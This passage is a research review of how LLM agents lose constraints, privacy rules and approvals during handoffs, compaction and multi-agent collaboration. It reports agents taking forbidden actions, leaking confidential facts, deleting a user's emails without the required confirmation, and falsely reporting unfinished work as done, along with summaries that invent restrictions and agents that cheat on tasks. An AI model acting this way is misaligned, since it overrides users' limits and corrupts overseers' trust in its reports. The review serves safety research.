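In the lookup task a row either arrives or doesn't, but a message in ordinary language can also mention a fact while making it seem unimportant. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a security approval is missing, so a summary must not yet go to an outside vendor. The agent that writes the handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not get in the way of the deadline. The executing agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

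The researchers call such an unresolved condition a blocker and describe it with four fields:

- the stop status, which is that the action must not go ahead;
- the prerequisite, such as the missing approval;
- the authority, meaning whoever can grant it;
- the fallback, which is what the agent may do meanwhile.

The paper then measures the artifact and the action separately. An artifact preserves the blocker if it still makes the action conditional on the prerequisite, and deactivates the blocker if it omits that condition or turns it into a caveat. Forbidden action is the share of runs in which the executing agent chooses an action that the original record prohibits.

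The main experiment had 1,296 runs on invented office tasks with six model configurations. In every run the reviewer had identified the blocker correctly, so any later loss came from the handoff. The researchers provoked these losses by having a model write each handoff under a particular kind of pressure.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
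| Passed on directly (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set beside a similar case from the past | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed, but with the fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |

The amount of damage to a message was a poor predictor of the harm that followed. Compression over several steps damaged the most artifacts, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent (which the paper calls "ownership deferral"). This is possibly because the fallback survived in nearly half of the compressed artifacts, so the executing agent still had a safe option.

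These rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, because the tests applied deliberate pressure and the executing agent's basic instructions were to treat the artifact as authoritative and caveats as no obstacle. A more suspicious agent would presumably have done less harm with the same messages. The rates also varied widely by model. Runs with GPT-5.4-mini had 22.7% of blockers deactivated and no forbidden actions, while runs with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in its reasoning mode had 64.8% of blockers deactivated and a forbidden-action rate of 58.3%.

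### Replaying the same artifact

A new protocol may change both how senders write and how receivers behave, and the final result mixes the two effects. Sun and colleagues separated them with a fixed-artifact replay. They saved 64 handoff artifacts, nearly all damaged, and repeatedly ran the executing agent on them, changing one thing each time. Each arm had 128 runs because every artifact went through two versions of the executor.

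With unmodified artifacts, the agent recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to 0. In another arm, they left the artifacts unchanged but told the agent to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the artifacts still had the blocker deactivated.

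The two repairs have almost equal endpoint success, but they would differ once the handoff was reused. If it went into a shared memory, or to another agent without the authorisation check, it would carry the weakened version of the blocker. A test that scores only final actions therefore can't distinguish a protocol that repairs messages from one that merely makes one receiver more careful. A more careful receiver may be all a team wants for a single risky action, but the team should know which repair the protocol provides.

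The replay also shows that the most important field is the stop status, which makes clear that the action has to wait. Leaving out only the prerequisite, the authority or the fallback still produced no forbidden actions, while leaving out only the stop status produced a forbidden-action rate of 7.0% and cut recognition to 40.6%. In a separate set of runs with newly written artifacts, adding the stop status alone reduced the forbidden-action rate from 81.2% to 0, while adding the prerequisite alone, which names the missing approval, reduced it only to 73.4%.

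The full repair also changed the artifact's recommended action to the fallback, but the agent probably wasn't just following a better recommendation, because the arm without the fallback kept the old one and had no forbidden actions either. A more serious limitation is that the researchers copied the missing fields from a record of the truth, which a working system doesn't have.

The model that wrote the artifacts also helped label them. As a check, five other models judged 240 artifacts without knowing which condition each came from. The majority judgment matched the original label in 93% of cases on whether the blocker still had force, but in only 65% on whether the artifact named the responsible authority. The deactivation rates are therefore fairly reliable, but any finding about artifacts that no longer name the authority is much less so.

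### Facts that outlast the rules on their use

Confidential information comes with similar rules. Someone might tell a scheduling agent about an appointment with an immigration lawyer and ask it to tell the coordinator only that they are unavailable. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 such scenarios for *Facts Without Rules*. Each contained facts that the next agent needed, along with boundary markers, phrases that limit who may learn something or qualify how certain it is. An LLM judge scored each fact and marker as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0) in the resulting handoff.

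When GPT-5-mini wrote handoffs without a hard word limit, it averaged 0.994 on facts and 0.954 on markers. With a 25-word limit, it scored 0.997 on facts but only 0.690 on markers. At the same limit, three other models scored above 0.97 on facts and between 0.526 and 0.580 on markers; the paper's summary figure for markers is about 0.57. The models omitted between a quarter and two fifths of the markers entirely, but omitted no fact entirely.

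Handoffs preserved some kinds of marker much better than others. In GPT-5-mini's 25-word handoffs, instructions not to disclose something scored 0.87, hedges such as "not confirmed" scored 0.48, and notes that a fact had been told in confidence scored 0.29. A test that includes only explicit prohibitions would miss most of this loss.

The original conversations averaged only 29 words, so a real summary would usually have to discard far more. When the researchers repeated the measurement on 493 records from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy benchmark, the score for markers under compression fell to 0.28.

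They next tested whether a missing marker leads to a leak. They gave a second agent the sensitive fact with different wordings of the rule and asked it to write something for an audience that should not learn the fact. With GPT-5-mini, 44 of 48 outputs leaked the fact when there was no marker, and 35 leaked it when the marker was "use discretion". A polite request to consider not disclosing the fact reduced this to 6, and a firm prohibition reduced it to 2. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, leaks also fell sharply between the vague phrase and the polite request. The paper attributes this drop to stronger wording, but the polite request was also the first version to mention disclosure, so being specific may matter more than being strict.

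The most effective repair gave every fact a typed field listing the audiences allowed to see it. Leaks fell to 0 of 48 for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek and to 4 of 48 for Qwen3-32B. When the researchers kept the structure but reversed the field's meaning, leaks rose to 44, 38 and 35, about as many as with no marker. Getting 5% of the audience labels wrong led to two or three leaks, and getting 30% wrong led to 11 to 15. The field's correctness therefore mattered more than its structure. The researchers had filled it in from their own annotations, and getting an agent to extract it reliably from a conversation is harder.

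Another attempted repair deleted forbidden phrases from the handoff. A search then found none of those phrases in 288 outputs, as expected, because the search used the same list as the deletion. Two outside annotators read 130 of the outputs and agreed that 10 still revealed the secret in other words.

Agents also leaked sensitive facts without a handoff. In a control, a single agent read the whole conversation, including the markers, and leaked in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. When a second agent instead received the sensitive fact with an explicit marker, it leaked in 2 cases with GPT-5-mini and 1 with DeepSeek. Agents sometimes break rules that they can see, so forwarding the entire conversation is not a safe substitute for a good handoff.

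A low leak rate can also be misleading. Over three handoffs in a row, with each agent recalling only part of what it had received, markers kept disappearing, but leaks sometimes became rarer because the agents had lost the secret along with the rule.

The judge in this study agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 sampled items. Adjusted for chance agreement, that is a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough for measuring a difference as large as the one between facts and markers.

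### Handing work to oneself

A long-running agent makes handoffs even when it works alone. When its context window fills up, the software around it usually has the model write a summary and then deletes most of the earlier text. This is called compaction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction used in OpenAI's Codex tool: "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task." The same model may continue the task, but it has only the summary in place of the deleted text.

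In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. An agent had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but after compaction it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. The instruction was also missing from the summary in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing, so counting deletions would have revealed fewer than half of the bad summaries.

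Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. To fix this, the researchers used a small model to read each user message, copy any constraint into a separate list, and attach the list to the summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints. Restating the constraint after compaction was less effective in the inbox test, where the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some agents ignored the rule even when it was in their context.

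Summaries can add rules as well as lose them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared summaries by two small open models with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% contained a restriction that did not exist, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. Most of the false permissions came from withdrawn approvals or from remarks by people who had no power to approve. Chu then replayed the next stage of work with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler of about the same length. Removing false permissions reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 to 7. However, Chu decided to pool those runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11.

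Removing invented restrictions had no clear effect. In the test that Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, a difference that chance could easily produce. Many of those agents still didn't know which target they were allowed to act on, and deleting a false sentence didn't give them that information. Changing the original prompt worked better. It had said vaguely that some actions need approval, and replacing this with a sentence on where such requirements come from reduced the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Two copies of one Claude model did the labelling. A human who read 60 of the items agreed with them on only 78%, and most of the disagreements arose because the human found more false rules, so the true rates may be higher.

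### Real sessions and repeated summaries

Nearly all of these experiments use invented tasks, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them according to one LLM judge and 24.5% according to another. Descriptions of what to build were lost in 6.2% of cases, instructions on how to work in 35.9%, and limits on what to leave alone in 36.8%. The overall loss is much smaller than in the inbox researchers' tests, which used other models and mostly planted constraints, so neither figure is a general rate. But Wang, Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern in their scenarios, where the rules about how to do a task were more likely to disappear than the task itself.

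Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Yet for models with very large context windows, scores hardly depended on how early the agent had to start summarising. The researchers attribute this to agents being able to recover their progress by rereading their own files, whereas the rules were only in the conversation. They found no evidence that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

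A rule can disappear permanently this way because each summary draws on the previous one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures the effect of such losses when the agent had to work out the information for itself. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows dials, buttons and lamps, and the player has to discover that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. Each attempt uses a new layout, so success depends on knowing the rules rather than remembering a sequence of moves. All the rules of a game fit in a 300-character note, and every model given such a note by the designer scored at least 4.6 out of 5.

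Liu compared four arrangements, each with eight attempts at a game:

- In *memory* (*M*), one agent makes all eight attempts and remembers everything.
- In *record relay* (*F*), a new agent makes each attempt after reading the full record of the earlier ones.
- In *compaction relay* (*C*), a new agent gets only a 300-character note, but the agent that wrote the note could read the full record.
- In *relay* (*R*), a new agent gets a 300-character note whose author had seen only the previous note and one attempt.

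Neighbouring arrangements differ in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the loss from changing agents was −0.05 points, so a new agent with the full record did as well as the original agent. Compressing the record once lost 0.82 points. Most of the loss, 1.82 points, came from compressing repeatedly, with each new set of notes based on earlier notes.

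All six models that Liu tested scored lower in the relay than with memory, and for most of them the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt. Letting the writer see the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures probably overstate the benefit because they come from the games with the largest losses. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of 0.64 points, or about 61%. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40% even on the games where it lost the most.

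Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions. When a rule takes several attempts to work out, the early agents have only observations that don't yet mean anything, so they leave them out, and later agents who could have made sense of them never see them. Better instructions can't easily fix this failure of selection, because the sender can't know what will turn out to matter. GPT-6.1 Sol's relay score of 1.65 changed very little when it was asked to revise the inherited note, or to keep a list of confirmed, rejected and open ideas. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score to 3.83, slightly more than the 3.47 it reached with short notes written from the full record.

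The scores come from the games, so the result does not depend on an LLM judge, though Liu did use one to check which rules the notes contained. The games are small and artificial, and the size of the loss may be quite different in real work. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This keeps the receiver's context short, but the writer has to read the whole record at every handoff, and the record grows as the work goes on. Once the record is too long for the writer to read, a longer note is the next best option.

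## When agents do not ask, combine or check

An agent that receives only a note has to work with whatever the writer included. In a conversation, it can ask for a missing fact, and either agent can notice and correct a misunderstanding. Agents often do neither, even on problems that one of them could have solved alone.

### The collaboration tax

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this harms performance by splitting puzzles between two agents. In one puzzle, the agents must find a route through a maze. Each sees a grid with about half its cells hidden. The two grids together show the whole maze, but neither agent can find the route from its own grid. They exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation or they reach the limit of 50 exchanges.

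For a model *M* and a task *T*, the collaboration tax is

tax(*M*, *T*) = *S*(one agent with the whole puzzle) − *S*(two copies of *M* with one view each),

where *S* is the average score from 0 to 1. A route that goes wrong halfway gets partial credit. A program calculates the score, and a small language model only extracts the final answer from the conversation. For mazes the program accepts any of 16 ways of numbering the grid, so a pair loses nothing by counting rows from the bottom.

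The researchers used 32 tasks of three types: spatial (mazes and routes), relational (questions about family trees and other networks) and constraint problems (such as scheduling and packing). They tested 11 models and ran each 50 times per task, for a total of 17,600 two-agent conversations.

Splitting a puzzle also makes it harder to read, because someone has to fit two partial views together. The researchers therefore added a control in which one agent received both partial views. The average scores were:

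| Family | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

Between 80% and 86% of the loss appears in the last step, when the two views go to different agents. A single model could usually combine the views, but pairs of models often failed to do so through conversation.

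The puzzles were easy for the strongest models but not for every model. When given the whole puzzle, GPT-5 averaged 0.994 and GPT-4o-mini only 0.575. A weak model's tax may therefore partly reflect difficulty with the puzzle itself.

### Four ways a conversation fails

A language model described what went wrong in 700 failed conversations. The researchers grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and sorted the themes into four stages: making claims that the evidence supports, asking the partner questions, combining both views, and re-deriving the answer before accepting it. The paper includes a failed conversation for each.

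Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were planning a route on a street map, and only one could see the walls. It listed them with rows and columns swapped, so a wall at row 3, column 1 was listed at row 1, column 3. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned around walls that did not exist. The first agent had stated that it could see the walls, so a rule that agents must name the source of every claim might not have caught the mistake.

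Two copies of GPT-4o-mini each had six clues to a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. They alternated for seven turns, each time announcing a clue and drawing a conclusion. Neither asked the other for a specific fact, such as whether the Spanish person drank water. They got one of the twelve details right.

Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to combine their views of a maze. The first suggested moving right and asked what the second could see. The second repeated the suggestion. The first agreed and asked again, but the second ended the conversation, and their answer was a single move.

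In another maze, the same model got almost everything right. One agent asked where the goal was. In a single message, its partner wrote out a combined map, proposed a route and ended the conversation. The map showed a wall on the route, and the first agent would probably have noticed it if it had checked the route against the map before accepting.

An LLM judge labelled which of the four stages each conversation contained. Two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two stages, and 13% contained all four. Combining and re-deriving were usually missing together, so the labels alone can't show which omission caused a failure.

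### What four instructions recovered

The researchers next added four clauses to the agents' prompt:

- Give the source of every value, and keep assumed values out of the final answer.
- In your second message, ask your partner one specific question.
- Before proposing an answer, list the facts from both views and what follows from them.
- Before either agent ends the conversation, the other must redo the route, sum or constraint check. "I agree" is not enough.

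They also tested four versions, each missing one clause. The table gives the percentage of the original tax that each version recovered, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Clauses in the prompt | All tasks | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38.3 ± 14.1 | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 41.4 ± 38.0 | 52.5 ± 32.3 |
| No sources | 27.7 ± 15.1 | 37.3 ± 16.2 | −2.4 ± 25.4 | 45.6 ± 35.3 |
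| No question | 18.4 ± 13.4 | 12.1 ± 26.0 | 18.4 ± 21.2 | 28.2 ± 20.5 |
| No combining | 36.3 ± 13.5 | 30.3 ± 9.9 | 27.5 ± 36.8 | 55.2 ± 22.1 |
| No re-deriving | 9.9 ± 13.4 | 2.3 ± 12.5 | 2.8 ± 37.5 | 29.4 ± 25.6 |

The four clauses together almost certainly helped, since the interval for all tasks runs from about 24% to 52%. The effect of a single clause is the difference between the top row and the row without that clause. If the rows are treated as independent, leaving out re-deriving reduced recovery by 28 points, give or take 19, so that clause probably matters. Leaving out the question reduced it by 20 points, give or take 19, which is borderline, especially with four such comparisons. The drops for sources (11 points) and combining (2 points) could easily be chance.

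The paper concludes that each family has its own bottleneck: re-deriving for spatial tasks, sources for relational ones and questions for constraint problems. Only the spatial result holds up under the same calculation, because in the other two families leaving out re-deriving did about as much damage as leaving out the supposed bottleneck. The table fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that re-deriving helps in all three families.

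The combining clause made almost no difference, although combining was the best single predictor of the tax in ordinary conversations. This may be because an agent that must redo a route through a divided maze has to combine the views anyway.

Part of the benefit may also have come from checking in general. The single agent always got a chance to review its answer, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.046. Pairs had no required review until the researchers added the re-deriving clause.

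With the clauses, conversations took fewer turns (15.9 instead of 18.2) but contained 43% more text. The experiment had no placebo arm with equally long but irrelevant instructions. However, the prompt without the re-deriving clause still had the other three clauses and recovered little, so prompt length probably doesn't explain the improvement.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's main analysis gives an average gain of 0.079. An appendix covering 31 of the tasks gives less than half that, a rise from 0.402 to 0.439. The paper does not name the model used for this test. Pairs averaged about 0.62 across all eleven models, so a starting score of 0.402 suggests the model was fairly weak.

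### Facts that only one agent holds

The prompt in those puzzles stated to both agents that their views differed. Asking is harder for an agent that doesn't know any information is missing. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. It uses the hidden profile, a design from social psychology in which the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the facts needed to identify the right one are spread among the members.

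In one task, four agents choose between three places to shelter. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a large fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. But an agent that doesn't know how high the river is may not think the dam release is worth mentioning.

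Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. On 18 of the tasks, every agent then had to state everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so nearly all the failures came from not sharing them.

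Milder instructions helped less. On three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored about 23% with no special instruction, 37% when told that their information might differ, and 47% when told to share all of it. Longer discussions did not reliably help, and accuracy fell when they were extended from 15 to 20 rounds.

A short protocol worked much better. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks, the protocol raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.

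The protocol adds both facts and objections, and no arm tested one without the other. The facts probably mattered more, because objections alone had mixed effects in another test. Instructing one of four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

People find hidden profiles difficult too. On the three tasks that human groups tried, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, well below the 60.4% that people reached when given all the facts. The shared facts in these tasks are deliberately misleading, so the agents' 30.1% accuracy can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary team misses something.

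### Agents that know the plan and ignore it

Sharing information is not enough if the receiver doesn't act on it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of two coding agents a different feature to add to the same software. Each agent works in its own copy of the code and can message the other at any time. A program then merges their changes, and the pair passes only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The two features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. In the solo baseline, one agent adds both features.

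In the first results, from January 2026, pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half the rate for a single agent. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The researchers also ran the pairs with messaging turned off. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but they did not significantly change the share of tasks passed for any model. Agents used as much as a fifth of their steps to communicate. In much of this communication, they settled who would edit which lines, which prevents conflicts but does not ensure that their code works together. One pair agreed on the lines to edit but never discussed the parameter values their code should use, and failed.

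Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Runs without conflicts also had a higher ratio of plans to questions. In *The Collaboration Tax*, however, successful pairs asked more questions. The results may differ because agents ask more questions when they are already in trouble. Many questions in CooperBench also went unanswered. Asking helps most when the agent can specify which fact it needs and its partner replies, as in the lookup task where asking first saved space.

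The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned a main cause to each. By their count, most failures happened after the information had arrived. In 26% of the runs, the agents had failed to communicate something, for example by not answering a question. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. In the remaining 42%, an agent knew what its partner was doing and still worked as if the partner's code would not exist.

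Dividing the work does not have to cause these failures. In a later version of the paper, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues reported that pairs of human developers solved about nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three in ten. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time.

### Newer models on the same tasks

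CooperBench (2026) later tested GPT-5.5 on 50 of the tasks. A single agent passed 51%. Two agents without access to each other's code passed 27%, so the newer model's pass rate still fell by about half when it worked in a pair this way. When the agents could exchange code through the version-control system Git, they passed 56%. The reported noise is about 7 points either way, too little to explain the difference between 27% and either of the other results.

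In CooperBench's May 2026 run on the full set of tasks, pairs with Git succeeded 51% of the time, a single agent 56%, and a team whose lead merged both features 61%. Git also introduced a new failure. In 32% of runs with Git, the two agents submitted identical code because each had copied from the other until only one feature remained.

The agents benefited from a shared notes page where they could see each other's work, but not measurably from structured messages for requests and responses. On 50 tasks, removing the notes page reduced passes from 31 of 50 to 15 of the 46 that finished. Removing the structured messages instead raised passes to 35 of 50, but made almost no difference on the full set of tasks.

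*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's tasks as broken. If nobody can pass those tasks, the highest possible score on the full set is 72%, and the newer results are closer to the limit than they look. The comparison between pairs and single agents is more reliable, because both attempt the same tasks.

*Relic* turns lessons from past failures into rules that the software enforces. On 47 tasks with the same model, a pair of agents using it passed 28 and a single agent passed 26. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the pair no longer did worse than the single agent.

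A more direct form of checking also gave mixed results. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), two GPT-5.5 agents worked one after the other, and the second often broke the first one's feature. The researchers had the first agent leave a runnable test and required the second to keep it passing. Passes rose from 5 to 8 on 14 tasks where such breakages were common, but fell by one on each of two other sets.

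All three gains came from fixing the failure the test was meant to prevent. But the researchers had designed the rule after seeing those failures, and a second run without the rule might also have fixed some of them by chance.

### When agents repair a mistake

Misunderstandings matter less if agents notice and correct them. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied this in a negotiation game. Two agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular amounts. Each can send up to five messages before they choose their purchases separately. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, neither scores. Each game has four rounds.

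Three models played 720 games in every combination of partners. The researchers kept only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information. Pairs with strongly conflicting goals earned 18.0% of the best possible joint reward without messages and 63.2% with them, so communication helped but still left more than a third of the reward unearned.

To see whether missing information explained the rest, the researchers showed both agents in pairs of GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash all the projects before they began talking. These pairs exceeded the supply in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%, but reached the best joint result no more often (50.0%, compared with 52.9%). An LLM judge found that misunderstandings of the partner's situation fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, while broken agreements hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

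Some agents agreed on a split but worked out a new one when it was time to buy, without referring to the agreement. Others chose a different purchase because it would earn them more. The second case may be selfish play rather than miscommunication, and the study can't fully separate the two.

The agents were much better at repairing obvious failures than hidden ones. After a round in which they exceeded the supply and scored nothing, they repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time and earned something in 83.3% of the following rounds. After a round that had worked but could have gone better, they repeated the same purchases 29.2% of the time. Both agents can see from a score of zero that something is wrong, but a mediocre score, like a silent failure in real work, gives them no reason to reopen the discussion.

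*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models repair misunderstandings. Two partners see the same room from different positions and must answer a question about it, such as how many shelves it contains. When a conversation took a wrong turn, human pairs recovered 79% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, recovered 28% of the time. The human pairs were also more accurate, at 95% against 72%, and used fewer than half as many words as the models on average. An LLM judge identified the recoveries, so the exact recovery rates are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

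### Weak models or bad habits?

Better models should remove these failures if weak models cause them, but if the cause is bad conversational habits, changing the instructions should help even with the same model.

There is good evidence that more capable models work together better. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the weakest models lost about half their solo score when they worked in pairs. GPT-5 apparently lost only about 6%, falling from 0.994 alone to 0.932 with a copy of itself. The paper describes the 0.932 figure inconsistently, but it cannot be the solo score. On constraint problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. A strong partner also helps a weak one. Pairs of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352, but GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76.

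However, a model that can solve a problem alone may still work poorly in a group. In HiddenBench, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in groups than alone with all the facts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 31 points. Li, Naito and Shirado found that GPT-5 variants did not substantially outperform the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in groups. A short protocol raised GPT-4.1 from under 4% to 80%, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

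The two explanations are compatible. A stronger model may do better partly because it asks and checks without being told to, in which case the same instructions would help it less. Sun and colleagues did not report the effect of their four clauses separately for weak and strong models, so their results can't settle this. That comparison would be fairly easy to run. If the clauses recover a similar share of the tax at every level of model strength, habits are a separate problem that better models will not solve by themselves. If they recover little with the strongest models, a team that uses those models would produce 43% more text for almost no benefit.

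## Labelling failures in transcripts

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers split the facts or planted the rule themselves, so they knew what the agents should have communicated. A developer who wants to know how often agents misunderstand each other in ordinary work has only the transcripts, and somebody has to read them and decide what went wrong.

The usual procedure is to write definitions of the failures, have at least two people label the same sample independently, and measure how well they agree. An LLM judge then labels the same sample, and if its labels are close enough to theirs, it labels the remaining transcripts. A mistake at any stage changes the final count, and some mistakes can make a useless protocol look effective.

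### Building a set of labels

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to create the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts first read about 150 transcripts from five multi-agent frameworks, without a list of failures to look for, until they stopped finding new kinds. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification.

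Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time without consulting each other. After each round they discussed their disagreements and rewrote, merged or removed definitions. By the end of three rounds their agreement had reached a kappa of 0.88, where

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Adjusting agreement between annotators for chance matters because most types of failure are absent from most traces. Two people who each marked a random 10% of traces as containing a failure would agree, on average, on 82% of all traces.

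A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it comes from only 15 traces and pools all the failure modes. If a rare mode did not occur in those traces, the figure is no evidence that people can recognise it. Agreement between people was 0.79 on two other frameworks that were not used to write the definitions.

The judge was OpenAI's o1 model, which received each trace with the definitions and some labelled examples. On traces that people had already labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.77. Without the examples, it found only 62% of the failures and its kappa was 0.58. The judge then labelled all 1,642 traces in the collection, which came from seven frameworks, at an average of $1.80 per trace.

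The o1 judge's accuracy of 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because the published figures imply that people had marked a failure in about 16% of their decisions. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) tested eight other models as judges on 393 MAST traces. With a plain prompt, the models found between 6% and 32% of the labelled failures, and none was as accurate as always answering "no". Most of the labels in that test had probably come from the o1 judge, so the result shows that judges disagree, but not which of them is right. It is still a good reason not to assume that MAST's kappa of 0.77 applies to a different model or prompt.

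### Which labels are miscommunication

About 32% of MAST's labels belong to the inter-agent category. The last column below, which is not part of MAST, applies the definition of miscommunication used so far.

| Mode | Meaning | Share of all labels | Miscommunication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% | Sometimes |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% | Yes, if the information came from another agent |
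| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% | Usually not |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that could affect another agent's decision | 0.85% | Yes |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% | Yes |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% | Usually not |

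The three modes marked "yes" make up just under 10% of the labels. Loss of conversation history, which MAST counts as a system design failure, can also leave an agent without something it was told, and accounts for another 2.8%. The inter-agent category's total is therefore roughly three times too high as an estimate of miscommunication.

These percentages come from the latest version of the paper. Later papers still quote shares from earlier versions, so two articles can give different figures for the same mode. The percentages are shares of labels, not of traces, since the 14 figures add up to 100 and one trace can have several labels. So 0.85% is not the probability that an agent withholds information during a run.

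Cemri and colleagues report how many traces had each failure in 400 runs with two open models. The judge found withheld information in 2 traces, a failure to ask in 36 and ignored input in 96. The rates depended heavily on the model. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company, agents ignored each other's input in 2 of 100 runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and in 42 of 100 with the much smaller CodeLlama.

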